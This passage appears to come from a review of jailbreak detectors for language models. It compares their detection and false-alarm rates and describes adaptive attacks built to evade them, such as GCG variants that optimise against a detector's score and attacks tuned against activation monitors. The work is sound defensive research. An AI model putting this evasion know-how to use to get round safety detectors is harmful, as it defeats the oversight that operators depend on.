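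The main figures also count any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters in each copy, which can destroy the harmful request and lead the model to give a harmless answer that still counts as a success. When GPT-4 judged whether the replies were jailbreaks, attack success on Vicuna was 46.4% with no defence, 23.5% with SmoothLLM and 13.0% with Gradient Cuff. This reduced Gradient Cuff's lead over SmoothLLM from 33 percentage points to about 11. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM did slightly better, with attack success of 1.9% against 2.8% for Gradient Cuff.

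Gradient Cuff has a clearer advantage in ordinary use, because it sends the prompts it accepts to the model unaltered. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Vicuna scored 46.2% with Gradient Cuff, 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 48.7% with the perplexity filter.

### Searching for a disturbance that restores refusal

Gradient Cuff draws its disturbances at random and combines them into one score. The detector in *Re-Triggering Safeguards* searches instead for a single disturbance that makes the model refuse, and flags the prompt as soon as it finds one. Lin and colleagues chose the form of the disturbance by testing three features:

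- **Where to add noise:** Noise in the embeddings restored refusals most easily. Noise deeper in the network had to be much stronger and rarely worked. Altering the text was harder to control, because deleting "not" changes a sentence far more than deleting "a".
- **Which token to disturb:** The last token worked best. It did better than tokens that another model had picked out as harmful or as part of a fictional story. The final detector disturbs the last token and some random ones.
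- **How many of a token's numbers to change:** Changing 5, 10 or 20 of them worked no better than changing one, and no particular one mattered more than the others.

Finding the right noise strength is harder, because the strengths that restore a refusal follow no simple pattern. Lin and colleagues therefore took about 1,000 disturbances that had worked and found the vocabulary token closest to each disturbed embedding. Some embeddings were still closest to the original token, but most of the rest clustered around a few other tokens, the anchor tokens. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, the fragment "oH" accounted for 52% of these, and the top three tokens for about 90%. For Qwen2.5, the most common was "aquarium", at 59%. The anchor tokens have no obvious connection with safety.

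In the first, guided stage of the search, the detector moves a token's embedding towards an anchor token, testing four points along the way, and then tries the next anchor. If no point produces a refusal, the detector moves to the second stage and tries random noise strengths between −30 and +30. It narrows this range whenever the model returns gibberish.

The detection rate rose steeply over the first 16 queries, reached about 90% by 50 queries, and kept rising as the number of queries approached 300. The next table compares the average number of queries the search needed with the number needed to try every setting.

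| | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach 90% of the final detection rate, guided | 4.49 | 1.28 | 4.55 |
| To reach 90% of the final detection rate, exhaustive | 4.61 | 1.57 | 5.62 |
| To reach the full detection rate, guided | 10.50 | 2.65 | 18.00 |
| To reach the full detection rate, exhaustive | 19.67 | 5.68 | 29.12 |

The guided search saves little on the easier prompts and about 40% to 50% overall. If the figures are averages over the prompts detected, the hardest tenth needed about 15 queries each on Llama 2, 65 on Vicuna and 140 on Qwen2.5. A budget of 50 queries would miss many of these prompts, so the average search length is a poor guide to choosing the budget.

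Detection rates also depended on the attack. Lin and colleagues used random search and I-FSJ as well as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Random search repeatedly changes a few neighbouring tokens in a suffix, and I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random search | 88% | 100% | 98% |
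| I-FSJ | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 65% | 68% | 52% |

The perfect scores for GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 are probably based on very few prompts, because they cover only prompts that had worked. In Lin and colleagues' test without a detector, GCG succeeded in only 3% of attempts on that model and PAIR in none.

False alarms were at most 2% on two sets of ordinary instructions. Under an any-hit rule, false alarms can rise with the budget, but Lin and colleagues plot only the detection rate against it. Their exhaustive search found no disturbance that made the model refuse a benign prompt, so the increase may be small for ordinary requests. Harmless questions about poisons or computer viruses may be closer to triggering a refusal, and neither set was designed to test them.

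### Closed models and disturbed prompts

For closed models, Lin and colleagues run the search on an open model and convert the result into a text prompt by replacing each disturbed embedding with the closest vocabulary token. If the closed model refuses the altered prompt, the detector flags the original.

A single altered prompt often failed to produce a refusal. The stronger "many-shot" version sends several altered prompts and flags the original if any of them produces a refusal. It generates these prompts by continuing the search and trying several nearby tokens for each disturbed embedding. The table gives detection rates for both versions.

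| Target model and attack | One altered prompt | Many altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, PAIR | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, AutoDAN-Turbo | 18% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5, PAIR | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 22% | 76% |

The extra queries increased detection by 38 to 56 percentage points. Lin and colleagues don't say how many altered prompts the stronger version sent, so the gain per query is unknown. They also give no false-alarm rate for either version, so part of the increase could come from the stronger version being more likely to flag any prompt.

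The open model should limit false alarms if the detector sends the closed model only disturbances that made the open model refuse, because the search should rarely find one for a benign prompt. But another result suggests that the test worked differently. When Qwen2.5 served as both the open model and the target, the text version detected 71% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, compared with 52% for the original embedding version. If the text version used only disturbances that had already restored a refusal, it couldn't detect more of the same prompts with the same search budget. The two tests must have differed in their prompts, their budgets or the rule for choosing candidates, and any of these could also affect false alarms.

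### Beyond Llama 2 and Vicuna

Much of the evidence comes from Llama 2 and Vicuna. The version of Vicuna that Hu and colleagues tested is Llama 2 trained further on about 70,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Gradient Cuff's refusal rate was still 14 percentage points higher on Llama 2, so the figures don't transfer reliably even between closely related models.

Hu and colleagues ran a smaller test on two unrelated models, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. Gradient Cuff raised refusals of Base64 prompts from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. It had less effect on GCG suffixes optimised for Vicuna, because the newer models already refused 89% and 76% of those prompts without it. The test included no GCG suffixes optimised for the newer models and no PAIR, TAP or AutoDAN prompts, and Hu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for either model. The results show that the method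 can work outside the Llama family but provide little evidence of how well.

The newest models in these tests are Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The Qwen3-8B result is a single success rate of 87%, and the results for the two closed models just compare one altered prompt with many. Only the curves for the older models show how detection rises with each additional query.

The advantage of varied disturbances over repeated samples seems the finding most likely to hold for other models, since it doesn't depend on a particular threshold or token. The number of queries required is much less likely to stay the same. Lin and colleagues' search took nearly seven times as many queries on Qwen2.5 as on Llama 2, and still caught fewer PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. The search has more chances to succeed on a model that refuses readily, so the models that most need protection may also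 need the most queries.

Refusals could also be harder to detect on newer models. RA-LLM checks only ten tokens of each reply, and Gradient Cuff looks for a short list of phrases. Neither check would work reliably on a model that reasons at length before answering, or that declines the dangerous part of a request while helping with the rest. The detector would then have to generate more of each reply or use another model to judge it, and either would require more computation per query.

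## Language-model detectors that read a single pass

Repeated queries mostly show a detector whether the model refuses, but a single forward pass provides more information than that. The model assigns a probability to each token in the prompt as it processes it, then produces a logit for every possible first token of the reply. A defender with access to the weights can add a backward pass to measure how strongly each token or parameter affects that reply. Other detectors use the network's internal activations.

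### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

where p is the probability the model gave to token x_i after processing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

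Perplexity filtering works against GCG because GCG's suffixes consist of tokens that rarely follow one another. Suppose the tokens in a 20-token request have a typical probability of 1 in 20, and those in a 20-token suffix have a typical probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then about 316. If the request is 200 tokens long instead, the perplexity is only about 33, so the filter can miss a short suffix in a long prompt.

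Candogan and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. The filter caught 98.6% of GCG prompts on Llama 2 and 75.3% on Vicuna, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of benign prompts. It caught no AutoDAN prompts on either model, because AutoDAN produces readable text. It also missed every prompt from PAP, an attack that wraps the request in persuasive arguments. Candogan and colleagues report a 100% detection rate for PAIR on Vicuna. This is hard to explain, since PAIR prompts are also readable and the same paper describes PAIR as able to avoid this filter.

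Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured the filter by AUC, the chance that a random jailbreak prompt scores as more suspicious than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The filter scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and between 0.01 and 0.03 on Cipher, an attack that teaches the model a code through a fixed role description and worked examples. That format makes Cipher prompts easier to predict than ordinary ones, so the filter almost always scores them as less suspicious than benign prompts.

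An AUC covers all thresholds, so it can hide poor detection at the low false-alarm rates an operator needs. The filter's AUC on AutoDAN was between 0.70 and 0.82 in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it caught no AutoDAN attacks at the threshold Candogan and colleagues used.

### Single Pass Detection

SPD reads the start of the reply instead of the prompt. It records −log p for the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions, which gives a 5 × 50 matrix. The probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so they also reflect how much probability lies outside the top 50.

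A support vector machine then classifies the matrix. This kind of classifier learns a boundary between two labelled groups, and the version in SPD allows a curved boundary by comparing each new matrix H with stored training examples H_i:

score(H) = Σ w_i · exp(−γ · ‖H − H_i‖²) + b

The weights w_i are positive for attack examples and negative for benign ones, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The detector flags the prompt if the score is positive.

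Candogan and colleagues suggest that the logits might differ because many attacks search for a prompt that makes an opening such as "Sure" likely, and increasing one token's probability tends to push the other logits down. They present this as an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't explain why they also found the probability spread over more candidates.

SPD doesn't flag a prompt just because the reply begins with "Sure". When Vicuna was asked to begin its answers to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", it did so 96.5% of the time, and SPD's false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

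For Llama 2, the training set contained 100 GCG prompts, 100 AutoDAN prompts and 400 benign prompts. For Vicuna, it contained 590 attack prompts, only five of them from PAP, and 400 benign prompts. All the attack prompts had succeeded against a model without a detector. The table gives results on separate test prompts.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, detected | 99.8% | 99.0% |
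| AutoDAN, detected | 100% | 95.8% |
| PAIR, detected | not tested | 79.3% |
| PAP, detected | not tested | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, false alarms | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Factual questions, false alarms | 0% | 11.7% |

The overall detection rate on Vicuna was 93.7%, but GCG and AutoDAN supplied 700 of the 875 test attacks. If each attack method counted equally, the rate would be 89.5%. The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the detector flags about 120 benign prompts for each attack it catches.

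The cause seems to be the logits rather than the restriction to one pass. When Candogan and colleagues trained the same classifier on values from the network's final layer instead, false alarms on Vicuna fell to at most 0.25%. Detection rose to 91% for PAIR but fell to 64% for PAP.

On Llama 2, SPD's main advantage over SmoothLLM is speed. With Llama Guard classifying the replies, the best version of SmoothLLM caught 99.8% of GCG prompts and 97% of AutoDAN prompts with no false alarms. On Vicuna, SPD was much better than SmoothLLM, even allowing for SPD's false alarms. The same version of SmoothLLM caught only 23.5% of AutoDAN prompts and 33% of PAIR prompts on that model.

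A smaller test on Llama 3 used 34 attack prompts for training and 70 for testing. SPD caught 98% of GCG prompts and 85% of PAIR prompts, and wrongly flagged about 2% of benign prompts.

### When only five probabilities are visible

With the OpenAI models, which reveal only the five most likely tokens at each position, SPD reads 25 positions and calculates probabilities from those five logits alone. Candogan and colleagues also applied the five-token limit to the open models to measure its effect on detection.

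| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

On Vicuna, the restriction reduced detection by about 15 percentage points and slightly increased false alarms. In a separate test on that model, detection was considerably worse with fewer than 20 tokens per position, and using more than five positions helped little. The extra positions therefore probably don't make up for the missing tokens.

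SPD's GPT-4 result comes from training on 15 attack prompts and testing on only 40. SPD caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts but only nine of the 15 GCG prompts. SmoothLLM caught all 15 GCG prompts but only four of the AutoDAN prompts, and it flagged at most 2% of benign prompts. On GPT-3.5, SPD caught 71% of GCG prompts, compared with 88% for LLM Self Defense, which asks the model to judge its own reply.

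### First-token confidence

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), by Chen and colleagues, flags a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token in the model's reply is below a threshold. The reasoning is that a jailbreak pulls the model in conflicting directions, so the model should begin its reply less confidently.

Confidence alone is an unreliable signal. Using low confidence to detect AutoDAN prompts gave an AUC of 0.87 on Llama 2-7B but 0.16 on Vicuna-7B, which means that on Vicuna-7B these prompts usually produced more confident replies than benign ones. This conflicts with the pattern behind SPD, where attacks spread the probability over more tokens. SPD can handle either pattern if its training set includes examples of it, but a fixed rule that flags low confidence can't.

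FJD adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that this raises the model's confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. They think this happens because jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the instruction. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction alone raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 0.16 to 0.79.

The detector also divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax. This can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence:

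| Logits of three candidate tokens | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10, 8, 8 | 79% | 58% |

The higher temperature reduces confidence more when several alternatives are equally plausible, as Chen and colleagues report is typical of jailbreaks. The temperature change made less difference than the instruction, raising the AUC for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B from 0.79 to 0.80.

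The next table compares the complete detector with three others on the 7B models.

| Detector | Llama 2, AutoDAN | Llama 2, Cipher | Vicuna, AutoDAN | Vicuna, Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GradSafe | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| FJD | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

FJD did better than these three detectors in nearly all the tests on six open models. One exception was AutoDAN on Guanaco-13B, where FJD scored 0.75 and the perplexity filter scored 0.77. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perplexity filtering is slightly better against GCG.

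FJD adds very little time. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to answer a set of benign prompts without a detector and 396 with FJD. But it took only 412 seconds with the perplexity filter and 405 with GradSafe, so avoiding an additional pass saved at most 4% of the time. With SmoothLLM, which makes ten extra queries, it took 1,568 seconds.

Another drawback of FJD is that the user receives the reply to the prompt with the instruction added. For benign prompts, these replies had an average similarity of 0.74 to the original replies, compared with 0.68 for SmoothLLM. An operator who wants to return the original reply has to process the prompt again without the instruction.

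### Asking the model for a grade

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, use the target model as a judge (this is a different Zhang from the Lipschitz-margin paper). The detector puts the user's prompt inside an instruction to grade how malicious it is from 0 to 100. It doesn't generate the grade, but takes the logits of the 101 number tokens at the first position, converts them to probabilities and calculates the average grade, s⁺. A second instruction asks how benign the prompt is and gives another average, s⁻. The final score is

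score = ½ · s⁺ + ½ · (100 − s⁻)

If a prompt gets 80 for maliciousness and 30 for benignness, its score is 75, and the detector flags it because the score is above the threshold of 50. Before averaging, the detector keeps only the 20 most probable numbers to reduce noise from unlikely grades.

Both instructions include example prompts with grades, which Zhang and colleagues call anchors. On Llama 3-8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of prompts across six attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of benign prompts, which included harmless requests that sound harmful, as well as maths and coding tasks. The table shows the results of removing parts of the detector.

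| Version | Attack prompts let through | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| No anchors | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Maliciousness grade only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Benignness grade only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

The anchors clearly matter, but a threshold of 50 may not suit every version. A higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms that occur when the maliciousness grade is used alone, and using only that grade would halve the number of grading passes.

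Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the score and an ideal grade. Part of the bound is 100 times the sum of two errors, one from inferring the grading rules from the anchors and one from the model's approximation. If these errors add to 0.5, the bound allows the score to be wrong by at least 50 points, enough to move a prompt from either end of the scale to the threshold. The theorem is therefore useful only if both errors are small, and it covers only the kinds of prompts the proof assumes.

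SelfGrader needs two passes over a prompt lengthened by instructions and examples. It took 0.77 seconds, and an undefended reply took 0.86, so running the check before replying almost doubles the user's wait. Llama Guard was slightly faster, at 0.71 seconds, but needed 22 gigabytes of extra memory. SelfGrader needed only 0.6 because it reuses the target model. Llama Guard let through 70% of the attack prompts when it judged the prompts alone.

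The perplexity filter took only 0.20 seconds but let through 94% of the attack prompts, including 62% of those from GCG. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor performance to a threshold calibrated on other datasets.

### Detectors that use gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model would have to change to comply with a prompt. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is high when the model gives that reply a low probability, and the gradient shows how to adjust each parameter to make the reply more likely. For harmful prompts, these adjustments should work against the model's safety training and follow a similar pattern from one prompt to another.

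To find that pattern, Xie and colleagues used two harmful and two harmless prompts. They divided Llama 2's parameter matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns, then compared gradients by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. They kept the roughly 200,000 rows and columns where the harmful prompts' similarity to the average harmful gradient exceeded the harmless prompts' similarity to it by more than 1. For a new prompt, the detector averages the similarity over these rows and columns and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 0.25.

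On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that can look unsafe, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 32 safe prompts, a false-alarm rate of 13%. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, it caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Llama Guard had similar precision but caught only 40% of the unsafe prompts.

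Many of the prompts in these tests are plain harmful requests, so the tests measure something different from jailbreak detection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on crafted attacks, GradSafe caught 95% of AutoDAN prompts, 22% of GCG prompts and less than 1% of prompts from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns.

GradSafe also depends on the target model's safety training. Xie and colleagues measured its performance on XSTest by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would give about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.94 with the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.57 with the version without safety training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" reduced the chat version's score to 0.91, while replacing it with a neutral "I" reduced the score to 0.69.

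*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses gradients to weaken a prompt instead of flagging it. It calculates the loss for the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and the gradient of that loss with respect to each token's embedding. The quarter of tokens with the largest gradient norms most influence that reply. The method multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 on Vicuna or 0.5 on Llama 2, and the model then generates a reply from the altered prompt.

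On Vicuna, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for Gradient Cuff. Token Highlighter has no detection rate, but it may lower the quality of answers to benign users because it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt. Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off for Token Highlighter combined with Self Reminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to respond responsibly. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

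| Defence on Vicuna | Attack success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With embeddings multiplied by 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| With embeddings multiplied by 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| With embeddings multiplied by 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |

Hu and colleagues say Token Highlighter needs one extra query, and GradSafe also needs one. Both queries include a backward pass, which adds computation and needs far more memory than a forward pass. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GradSafe took 3.2 seconds per prompt and over 50 gigabytes of extra memory, more than a single one of their graphics cards could hold. Token Highlighter took 29 gigabytes and 28 seconds, though that time probably includes generating replies. In Chen and colleagues' test, GradSafe added only 3% to the total time, so the relative time it adds depends heavily on the hardware and the length of the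 replies.

### What replaces the queries

| Detector | Access needed | Data needed for setup | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Probabilities of the prompt's tokens | Prompts for setting a threshold | One forward pass |
| SPD | Logits at five positions, or the top five at 25 | Labelled attacks and benign prompts | Start of the reply, plus a small classifier |
| FJD | First-token logits | Labelled prompts for choosing the temperature | A short instruction |
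| SelfGrader | First-token logits of number tokens | Example prompts with grades | Two forward passes |
| GradSafe | Weights and gradients | Two harmful and two harmless prompts | One forward and one backward pass |
| Token Highlighter | Weights and gradients | Prompts for choosing how far to shrink embeddings | One forward and one backward pass |

The perplexity filter and SelfGrader can use a separate open model, but this takes more memory. The other four detectors need information from the target model. An outside defender can't use GradSafe or Token Highlighter on a closed model, and can use SPD or FJD only if the provider reveals token probabilities.

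Settings chosen for one model may not work on another. With temperature scaling but no instruction, first-token confidence had an AUC of 0.89 for AutoDAN on Llama 2-13B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. Chen and colleagues warn that even different versions of a model can respond differently to the same instruction. The detector might also need a new design for a model that reasons before answering, since the first tokens would belong to the reasoning instead of the reply.

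### Attacks and benign prompts absent from training

A single-pass detector is less useful if it catches only the attacks it was trained on. To check for this, Candogan and colleagues trained SPD on some attacks and tested it on others, using Vicuna. The table gives the detection rates. They label the random-search attack "Adaptive", but it was not adapted to SPD.

| Attacks used in training | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
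|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 71% | 0% | 5% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | under 3% | 99% | 0% | under 3% |
| PAIR | 34% | 46% | 13% | 83% | 84% |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 98% | 63% | 96% | 13% | 44% |
| GCG and PAIR | 99% | 92% | 2% | 71% | 68% |

SPD often recognises a new attack that resembles one it was trained on. Training on GCG helps it detect random search, since both optimise a suffix, and training on PAIR helps it detect PAP, since both use a language model to rewrite the request. It can fail almost completely on less similar attacks. After training on GCG and AutoDAN, it caught only 13% of PAIR prompts, barely above the 12% false-alarm rate of the fully trained version. Variety in the training set therefore matters more than size, which is consistent with the earlier finding that SPD catches most attacks after training on one example of each type.

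Candogan and colleagues argue that this dependence is a minor drawback because retraining takes only seconds. But the defender needs examples of a new attack before retraining, so the first people to use it may get through undetected.

Detectors that don't learn from labelled attacks depend less on having seen the attack before. With a handwritten instruction, FJD had an AUC of 0.86 for Cipher on Vicuna-7B. Chen and colleagues then replaced the instruction's words with embeddings trained to make the model confident on benign prompts and uncertain on jailbreaks. The AUC for Cipher rose to 0.93, although the embeddings were trained only on GCG and AutoDAN. SelfGrader's anchors cover categories of harm instead of particular attacks. Its weakest result was on MultiJail, a set of harmful questions in other languages, but it still let through only 12% of those prompts.

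Benign prompts unlike those in the training set can also cause false alarms. When Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on coding tasks, which were absent from its training set, it wrongly flagged 0.2% of them on Llama 2 but 67.6% on Vicuna. Adding 200 coding examples to the training set reduced the Vicuna figure to 8.6%. An operator may therefore need to retrain SPD when users start sending new kinds of prompts, even if the attacks stay the same.

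## Language-model detectors under adaptive attack

Few jailbreak detectors have faced attacks as strong as those Nasr and colleagues used to break most of 12 published defences. Adaptive tests of these detectors differ in what the attacker could see, how long the attack lasted and who designed it, so when a detector holds up, it is hard to tell whether its queries are the reason.

### Gradient Cuff against three adapted attacks

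Hu and colleagues adapted the attacks PAIR, TAP and GCG to target Gradient Cuff, a detector that uses up to 110 queries per prompt. The adapted PAIR and TAP have only black-box access. If the detector rejects a candidate prompt, they treat the rejection as a refusal by the model and continue rewriting the prompt. The adapted GCG is given white-box access and the detector's settings, and searches for a suffix that works on perturbed copies of the prompt as well as on the original.

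The table gives refusal rates with the false-alarm ceiling at 5%, including refusals by the model itself.

| Attack | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, adapted | Vicuna, ordinary | Vicuna, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The standard errors are up to five percentage points, so only the fall for PAIR on Vicuna is clearly more than chance. In that case, 64.4% of the adapted prompts got a reply without a refusal phrase, compared with 30.6% of the ordinary ones.

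Hu and colleagues explain the GCG result by noting that the suffix has to work on the original prompt and on all the disturbed copies, which makes the search much harder. Their measurements of the gradient length, the score that Gradient Cuff compares with its threshold, support this. On Vicuna, adaptation lowered the median score from 876 to 636, still well above the threshold of 131, and three-quarters of the adapted prompts scored above 375.

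The same measurements suggest that the attack was weak. On Llama 2, at least a quarter of the adapted prompts still had about the maximum score of 1,013, which means that the model refused every disturbed copy. The search for a suffix that survives disturbance had made no visible progress on those prompts. The attack also used the same set of disturbances throughout, while the detector draws new ones for each check.

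The paper does not explain the PAIR result. PAIR can rewrite the whole request, so it may find wordings that the model still answers when disturbed, which an attack that only adds a suffix can't easily do. But TAP also rewrites whole requests and received the same feedback, and adapting it made almost no difference on Vicuna.

Both adapted attacks stop at the first prompt that gets through. Some of these prompts probably get through by luck and are caught when the detector checks them again with new disturbances. An attacker who kept only the prompts that passed repeatedly might do better than these two attacks did.

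Gradient Cuff still did better than the other two defences, even though the attack was adapted to Gradient Cuff and the others therefore had an easier test. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff refused 1.91 times as many adapted PAIR prompts as SmoothLLM and 1.82 times as many as the perplexity filter, which implies that each of those refused fewer than 20%. SmoothLLM did no better than the perplexity filter, although it used 110 copies of each prompt and the filter needs only one pass.

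### Adapted PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo

Lin and colleagues tested their Re-Triggering detector, which searches for a disturbance that restores a refusal, and four other defences against adapted versions of PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. They do not describe the adaptation further or give an attacker budget.

The table shows attack success rates in percent, first for the ordinary attack and then for the adapted one. RESTA is a variant of SmoothLLM that perturbs embeddings instead of characters.

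| Defence | Vicuna-13B, PAIR | Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 2, PAIR | Llama 2, AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen2.5, PAIR | Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 → 69 | 75 → 75 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 | 60 → 60 |
| Perplexity filter | 69 → 69 | 75 → 75 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 | 60 → 60 |
| Erase-and-check | 6 → 18 | 37 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 14 → 23 | 6 → 6 | 34 → 41 |
| SmoothLLM | 55 → 63 | 52 → 52 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 28 | 25 → 29 | 53 → 49 |
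| RESTA | 30 → 36 | 44 → 48 | 0 → 2 | 20 → 25 | 22 → 24 | 49 → 46 |
| Re-Triggering | 0 → 2 | 26 → 33 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 17 | 4 → 4 | 29 → 30 |

Lin and colleagues' detector has the lowest or joint lowest figure in every column, and it stops nearly all PAIR attacks even after adaptation. It is much less effective against AutoDAN-Turbo. On Llama 2, the adapted attack succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 31% without a defence.

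On Qwen2.5, adapted AutoDAN-Turbo did slightly worse than the ordinary version against SmoothLLM and RESTA. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The drops and several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues adapted only attacks that rewrite the prompt in readable language. They didn't try a white-box attack that optimises directly against the embedding noise, which would be a harder test of a detector built on that noise.

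### Adapted attacks on single-pass detectors

There is less evidence about detectors that use the logits of a single pass. The previous section's results for SPD, FJD and SelfGrader all come from attacks designed without regard to the detector.

FJD may be especially vulnerable to a white-box attacker. It looks for low first-token confidence, and GCG makes a chosen opening more likely, so even the ordinary attack partly works against it. SelfGrader's grade comes from the target model, so the attacker can try to influence the grade as well as the reply.

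GradSafe, which compares gradients, is the one detector from that section with a published adaptive test among these studies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked it along with three detectors that read activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. (This is a third Zhang, after those of the Lipschitz-margin and SelfGrader papers.) The three activation detectors work as follows:

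- HiddenDetect checks how closely the activations at certain layers point in a direction typical of refusals.
- HSF runs a small classifier on the last layer's activations for the final few tokens.
- SaP learns a region of safe activations at one layer, bounded by flat faces, and flags any prompt that falls outside it.

The attacker had white-box access to the model and the detector. Zhang and colleagues used a version of GCG that optimized for both the harmful reply and a low detector score, and they tuned the balance between the two for each detector. They set every threshold to give about 5% false alarms on ordinary benign prompts. The last row is for their own detector, MTK.

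| Detector | Ordinary GCG detected, Llama 2 | Adapted GCG detected, Llama 2 | Adapted GCG detected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The figures for ordinary GCG come from a separate test. The paper describes that test's prompts ambiguously, but the detection rates are far too high for them to have been the adapted ones. On Vicuna, between 81% and 92% of the prompts adapted to evade the first four detectors still produced a jailbreak.

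Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to detectors that monitor a fixed point in the network. An attacker can make the activations look harmless there while the rest of the network still processes the harmful request. SaP's region, for example, has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for prompts that stay inside it and still succeed as attacks.

### A detector that follows the prompt through every layer

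Zhang and colleagues propose Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) as a repair. MTK keeps the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts as a reference. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten closest benign ones. If the new prompt is benign, this average should be low at every layer. A jailbreak prompt tends to be closer to the malicious examples at some layers and move towards the benign ones in the deeper layers. A separate program, trained only on benign prompts, flags unusual sequences of these averages. MTK needs one pass and no examples of jailbreaks.

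Zhang and colleagues also attacked MTK. They used three substitute goals based on distances to the reference prompts, because an attacker can't follow a gradient through a ranking. They tried nine settings of each on Llama 2, with 1,000 rounds of optimisation per attack. They estimated that the share of prompts that both worked and escaped detection averaged about 8% and never exceeded 19%.

That estimate multiplies the attack success rate by the share of prompts that MTK missed. The product is correct if attack success and detection are independent, or if the detection rate was measured only on prompts that worked, but the paper doesn't establish either. In one setting, 38% of the prompts worked and MTK missed 48%. The product is 18%, but if every working prompt was among those missed, the true figure would be 38%.

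The substitute goals are also a weaker test than an attack on the detector's actual score. An attacker can search for low-scoring prompts without the score's gradient, much as PAIR searches for jailbreaks using a model's replies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a search, and they acknowledge that a future attack might keep a prompt's activations close to benign ones throughout the network.

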